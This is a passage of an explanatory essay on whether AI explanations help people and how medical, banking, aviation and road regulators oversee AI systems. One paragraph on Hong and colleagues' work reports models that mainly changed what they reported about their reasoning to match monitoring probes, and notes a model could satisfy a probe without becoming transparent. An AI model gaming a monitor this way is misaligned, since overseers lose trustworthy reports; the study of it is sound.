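Results in the rest of medicine are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with AI advice alone and 82.7 per cent when it came with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial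 intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

In an earlier trial, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw X-rays with highlighting that could have shown them that a model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

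The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73 per cent. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this way. The trial used written cases rather than real wards, but it is direct evidence against relying on this kind of explanation to protect patients from a faulty system.

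### Can the reader check the argument?

Experiments outside medicine help explain why the results vary. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing pattern to find. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Seeing its explanation as well left accuracy about the same, at 48.8 per cent, but made them more confident. In a second experiment with 100 people, none of the information the researchers added to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy.

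A study using questions from the American law school admission test found the opposite. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with help from an AI that got six of the ten right. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for those who also saw its explanations, which was better than the AI's own 60 per cent. The group that saw explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5 per cent in the other group.

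A likely reason is that readers could check a verbal argument against the question in front of them without knowing whether the argument described the AI's computation. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help people judge an answer if it contains a good argument. It is much less useful for judging the system, since a biased model can also produce good arguments.

When readers can't check an explanation's argument, it may persuade them without helping them judge the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. The shares below follow from their reported accuracy figures.

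| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Written reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and barely more likely to accept wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues are a little harsh in calling it persuasive but not informative. Only the arguments for and against an answer clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. The largest improvement in overall accuracy over no explanation was 6.6 points, but with 25 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups by about 5 points.

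People do not necessarily prefer the explanations that help them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning.

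Readable models can have the same drawback. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula's inputs and weights, and others saw only its estimates. People who saw a formula with two inputs were best at predicting its estimates. But when the formula greatly overpriced an odd flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the inputs and weights were less likely to correct its estimate. The details seem to have distracted them, since a notice pointing out the flat's unusual features helped in a later experiment.

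Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, found that explanations helped 4,302 online participants classify extracts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations helped most when participants were unsure of themselves. They also made participants more likely to abandon a wrong first impression, even when the AI was wrong too.

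### The case for explanations

Most of these trials ask whether an explanation improves a decision on the spot. Explanations also have uses before and after it.

A borrower who is refused a loan may want to challenge the decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed giving such people a counterfactual explanation, such as "the lender would have approved the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher." The applicant can check whether the lender recorded the right income, and an auditor can enter the higher figure and see whether the decision changes. Neither has to interpret the model's weights. But many such explanations may be true at once, and a lender could choose the least embarrassing one. For example, it might mention income when a different postcode would also have changed the result.

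Developers use explanations to find faults before release. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented the explanation method LIME, deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A developer can follow up such a suspicion by testing the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow, so the explanation needs to point to a likely fault but doesn't have to be exact.

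Oh defends post-hoc methods on similar philosophical grounds. Science often advances through simplifications that scientists know to be partly false, and Oh argues that an approximate explanation can yield knowledge if people state its limits and test what it suggests. A biologist might use SHAP to find which genes a disease model relies on, then test those genes in the laboratory. She wants to understand the disease, so the laboratory result matters more than how accurately SHAP described the model.

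Oh supports this with computational reliabilism, the theory that Durán and Jongsma used against post-hoc explanations. But the defence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Oh limits it to models that scientists can examine freely, excludes generative AI, and assumes that the model already approximates the phenomenon well. The defence also depends on a later experiment, which the nurse on her night shift has no time to run.

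### What would settle each question

Researchers can test whether explanations are faithful by scoring them on model organisms, whose rules are known, and counting false findings as well as correct ones, as they do with audits. When nobody knows a model's rule, they can use the explanation to predict how changing an input mentioned in the explanation will affect the output, then make the change and check the result.

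Written reasoning needs repeated testing because each round of training can change it. Hong and colleagues trained models to bring their reasoning into line with the probes, and the best method for each task and model raised agreement by an average of 25.5 per cent. The models changed how they calculated in multiplication, but mainly changed what they reported in the other two tasks. A model could learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more transparent, so researchers should measure improvement with tools that weren't used in training. The gains held up when Hong and colleagues did this.

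Larger and better-matched trials are needed to establish whether explanations help people. Researchers should give every group the same advice, so that only the explanation differs, and report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests first watching people do the task without explanations to find out what information they lack. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, explanations helped people spot deceptive texts. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing that readers couldn't see for themselves.

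It is hard to test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, because good systems rarely give it. Suppose clinicians follow wrong advice 30 per cent of the time, and a hospital wants to know whether explanations reduce this to 25 per cent. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs about 1,250 judgements of wrong advice in each group. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each group must make about 6,250 judgements overall. Spitzer's four groups made 2,020 in total.

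## What medicine, banking, aviation and road transport require

Regulators can't wait for trials of that size before deciding which systems to allow. Each sector combines inspection with evidence about outcomes in its own way, and a system that would pass in one could fail in another.

### A doctor who can check the reasoning

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, subject to four conditions that the FDA explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors. It must work from ordinary medical information and advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation,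 so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition about review by explaining in plain language who the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. A company can supply almost all of this without revealing its code. But the FDA also says it helps if clinicians can understand how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, which is much harder with a neural network than with a paper chart.

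Transparency can therefore replace the FDA's own checks. The developer needs no clearance if a clinician can check the software's reasoning and the software meets the other conditions. If the clinician can't check the reasoning, the FDA regulates the software as a device.

The ward alarm would be a medical device. The FDA doesn't accept that clinicians can review the basis of an urgent recommendation, because they are unlikely to have time. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but the same software would be a device if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. The alarm predicts intensive care within twelve hours, from readings it takes every fifteen minutes.

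The exemption's weak point is its assumption that clinicians who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, but treats it mainly as a problem of urgent decisions. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians diagnosed written cases with no patient waiting, and explanations still did little to protect them from biased advice. The FDA says developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but requiring that test every time would be safer.

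### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route doesn't require prospective testing on people. Developers can often rely on old records, the kind of evidence that would have passed the asthma rule.

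In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined what developers had reported about 691 cleared devices. They found no description of the study design for 323 devices. Six had data from randomised trials, and three had data on patient outcomes. A later census of clearances up to December 2025 states a similar finding in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

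These counts cover only public evidence, and the FDA may have seen more. Some devices, such as those that only measure the size of an organ on a scan, don't need a trial of patient outcomes. But hospitals have to choose between products using the public evidence, which for most products falls far short of what London would require.

The FDA has a more developed answer to the problem of updates. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can get planned changes authorised in advance if it describes them, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. A supplier that wanted to retrain the alarm every year would commit to the tests before it knew their results.

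Some of the FDA's guidance on AI devices is unfinished. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft on managing these devices throughout their life, which the FDA still lists among the guidance it plans to complete. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. For devices based on generative AI, the FDA (2026) had only issued a discussion paper, in August, asking how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

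### Five hundred acne patients in Utah

Utah is running a pilot whose results determine how much humans check an AI system's work. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering adults AI prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone, and the software chooses a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved options, all applied to the skin.

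Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, instead says that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100, and that the later sample is 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets that include 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

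Suppose physicians review 500 decisions and find no error. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. If 20,000 people used the app, up to 120 could still get the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for an acne cream that a patient can stop using, but it wouldn't be for chemotherapy.

The targets are less demanding than a clean record. Agreement of 95 per cent allows 25 disagreements in 500 decisions, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 7 per cent. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, that rules out only a rate above 3 per cent. Even the wrong acne cream seldom causes serious harm, so the software would probably meet the second target whether or not it prescribed well.

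The 10 per cent sample is a weak check on uncommon mistakes. If the software issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a mistake in one of every 200, reviewers would read 100 prescriptions a month and have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. They would need six months to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Physicians will also review every reported side effect, so they should hear about visible harm sooner. A less noticeable mistake, such as prescribing a treatment that does nothing, could take much longer to find.

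The software's agreement with a physician is only a proxy for what matters, whether the patient's skin improves. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly and that Nolla sends the state monthly figures, including any outcomes it has observed. Those figures would be more informative if the state could compare them with results for similar patients who saw a doctor.

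An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that the agreement rate depends on how reviewers count it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the software recommended. When one physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. With those reviews included, at least one physician approved in 97 per cent of cases. Second physicians saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so their reviews could only raise the figure. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

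Utah's medical licensing board learned of the renewal pilot only after it began, and in April called for its suspension. A status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written after about three months, recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

Utah oversees Nolla more through a contract than by inspecting its model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. Nolla may share data with state-vetted outside auditors after removing patients' identities. The agreement lasts a year and is not an endorsement.

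Utah also can't waive federal law, so a company could meet all of the state's targets and still be breaking it. Under the FDA's guidance, software is a device if it analyses medical images or advises patients directly, and Nolla's appears to do both. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software needed the FDA's review before the pilot began. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, argues that Doctronic's software is a device too, and noted that the FDA had not commented publicly on Doctronic's pilot.

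### How banks check their models

Banks have checked statistical models under formal guidance for longer than most industries. From 2011 the main American guidance was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other texts the agencies withdrew at the same time, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

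The new guidance describes three parts of validation, a word that banks use for inspection as well as evidence of results:

- conceptual soundness: reviewers examine a model's design, assumptions and data;
- outcomes analysis: they compare its predictions with what later happened;
- ongoing monitoring: they check whether it still works as products, customers and markets change.

The people who review a bank's model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. They generally finish validating a model before the bank first uses it, so inspection and tests on past data come first and evidence from real use follows. If the bank has an urgent need, it can start using the model earlier under tighter controls. Bank examiners can look at all this work, but the public can't.

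The agencies don't require models to be readable. They accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for reviewers than examining a model's theory. A bank that buys a model may never see the code or training data, but it should still learn how the vendor designed the model and check its results.

Outcomes analysis works well for loans because banks make so many. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults, and chance typically shifts that number by about 14. If 260 default, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed in a way the model didn't account for. But the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects everyone in a certain trade could have excellent default figures for years, for the same reason that pneumonia records couldn't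 show how asthmatic patients would do at home.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing, so a bank has to decide for itself how to control a chatbot that advises its loan officers. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

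### The right to a reason

People who are refused credit can sometimes find errors that the bank's figures don't show, but only if they know why they were refused. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives American applicants a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply say that an applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that lenders using complex algorithms were not exempt.

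Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a points system can choose its reasons for refusing an applicant by comparing her points for each factor with the average among people who narrowly passed. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose she got 10 points for her debts and 5 for time in her job, while people who narrowly passed averaged 32 and 15. Her shortfalls are 22 and 10, so her debts are the main reason. The commentary also lets the lender compare her with all applicants. If they averaged 34 and 40, her shortfalls would be 24 and 35, and the lender could lawfully report time in her job as the main reason instead.

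A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender needs a method such as SHAP to divide up the score, and must make another choice about what to compare the applicant with. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough.

European law requires more in some cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that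 result.

The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Neither would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which a company can produce even when its model is a black box.

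Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the court held that a company can't use it as a blanket excuse. The company has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This form of graded access addresses the fear that every explanation will expose a company's model to rivals.

The GDPR also lets people request human review of an automated decision and contest it, and the court reasoned that they can't do that effectively without an explanation. The ruling therefore gives legal support to one part of the constitutive reading of the priority claim, that people are owed openness. But these rules cover only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court extended them to a score that a lender relies on heavily. The rules may not apply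 if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other facts.

### Aircraft software that nobody can test enough

Before approving flight software, aviation regulators inspect how engineers built it rather than relying on outcomes, because no practical test can confirm a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept, developers of the most critical software trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They also show that their tests exercise each condition in every decision in the code.

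A neural network doesn't fit this method, because nobody can trace a requirement to a weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and document the training. Developers then verify the trained model, and verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

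EASA also asks developers for quantified limits on how much worse a model could do on new cases than in tests. A standard limit of this kind, for a fixed model and n independent test cases, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. With δ at 5 per cent and 1.5 million test cases, the margin is 0.001. That is useful for a runway detector with a backup, but it is nowhere near one in a billion. A safe design therefore still has to surround the network with monitors and conventional software that can take over.

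EASA's explainability objectives distinguish two audiences. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough recorded data and analysis to work out why the system behaved as it did. Pilots and controllers need explanations they can understand in the time available, and a warning when the system is outside the conditions it was built for. A pilot with four seconds to act may need only the warning. EASA asks for more as software takes on more of the crew's work.

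The concept paper isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on the same ideas.

Even close inspection of readable software can fail if the inspectors depend on the developer. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. The aircraft's MCAS software was conventional code that any engineer with access could read. It could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

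### Permission to drive

Most countries outside North America that make or import many cars apply UN rules that require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It requires them to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For cases where another car cuts in, the regulation's guidance uses a careful human driver as the standard for what is preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

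The manufacturer of a car with an automated driving system has to explain the system's design and safety analysis to the approval authority, which also tests the car on tracks and roads. The manufacturer may keep confidential material on its own premises, but the authority's assessors may inspect it there. The car also has a recorder that logs when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over. After a crash, investigators can use this record to establish who was in control, even if they don't understand the software.

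Earlier rules for automated driving covered a narrow task, but in January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general. They call for a safety management system, a safety case, tests and reports from cars in use. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of one death in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet that target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death (the 3/n rule), or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's whole fleet has driven 271 million miles. A manufacturer therefore has to depend on simulation and a safety case until its cars have been on the road for years.

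American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without prior approval, and regulators can order a recall if they find a defect. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California can withdraw that permission if it finds something unacceptable.

It did so on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several cars had entered a closed construction zone, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept driving on city streets.

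California didn't need to read the software to make this decision, which makes it a clear case of regulation by outcome. The outcome it acted on was a dangerous act rather than an injury. Because near-misses are far more common than deaths, a regulator who counts them can act much sooner. Waymo's good average record didn't settle the matter, because an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves at a road closure. The state also limited the ban to the roads where the problem had appeared, as a hospital might withdraw an alarm only from its kidney ward.

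Regulators who judge a system by its outcomes depend on honest reports. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal regulators. The car's own video showed the dragging, so the authorities needed access to its records but not to its neural network.

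### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets common requirements for "high-risk" systems, but few of these requirements apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already govern, such as medical devices.

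Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it properly. The supplier must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but the article doesn't clearly require a readable model.

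Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so its effect depends largely on technical standards and on who checks compliance. Suppliers of credit-scoring systems will mostly check their own. Medical devices that already need outside assessment will also have their AI assessed externally.

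Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities further access, to the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. The Act thus puts documents, data and testing ahead of the code. That order fits the case of the health algorithm that predicted costs, where researchers found the fault by examining records and a design choice.

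Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules, this right covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The article isn't in the chapter that contains the postponed duties, so it is debatable whether people can use the right before those duties begin.

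For aircraft and road vehicles, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to their own regulators.

### Why the sectors differ

| Rules | Evidence about outcomes | Open to inspection, and by whom | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, exempt advice software | No FDA review of it | Basis of each recommendation, by the clinician | Inspection |
| FDA, AI devices | Often tests on past records | Developer's submission, by the FDA | Evidence of performance |
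| Utah acne pilot | Agreement with physicians; adverse events | Prescriptions, by physicians; reports, by the state | Outcomes, in stages |
| US bank models | Predictions against results | Design and data, by the bank's reviewers and examiners | Inspection and testing, then results |
| US and EU credit refusals | None for the applicant | Reasons or an explanation, by the applicant | The decision, then its reasons |
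| EASA's proposals | Tests with stated error limits | Development records, by certifiers | Inspection |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Track and road tests; later reports | Design and safety analysis, by the authority | Inspection and tests together |
| California robotaxis | Crashes and dangerous acts | Incident records, by the state | A permit, then outcomes |
| EU AI Act, once in force | Declared accuracy | Instructions, by deployers; records and, if necessary, code, by authorities | Documents and tests, before code |

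The requirements differ partly because harm shows sooner in some fields than in others. When a driverless car enters a closed road, witnesses see it and the state can act within days, whereas a bad loan may take years to default. Harm accumulates while a regulator waits for slow feedback, so inspecting the design beforehand is more useful in those fields.

The evidence available also depends on how often cases repeat. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, and a large bank decides on thousands of loans, so both can measure common errors precisely. Catastrophic airliner failures are too rare to count and too harmful to learn from by trial and error, so regulators have to rely on the development records. The size of the possible harm matters too. ABC News reports that Nolla chose to start with acne partly because treating it carries little risk.

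The law also requires explanations for people who can act on them. A borrower who is refused a loan knows her income and can tell the bank if it recorded the figure wrongly. An airline passenger can't usefully challenge a collision-avoidance system's output, and an explanation after a crash would come too late to help her. In medicine, the FDA expects the clinician to do the checking, though the patient lives with the result and may weigh its risks differently.

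These differences don't explain everything. A ward alarm should be one of the easiest systems to judge by outcomes, because it scores thousands of patients a year and its mistakes show within hours. Yet a supplier may be able to sell one in the United States without any prospective trial. Under current rules, the hospital would often have to run that trial itself.
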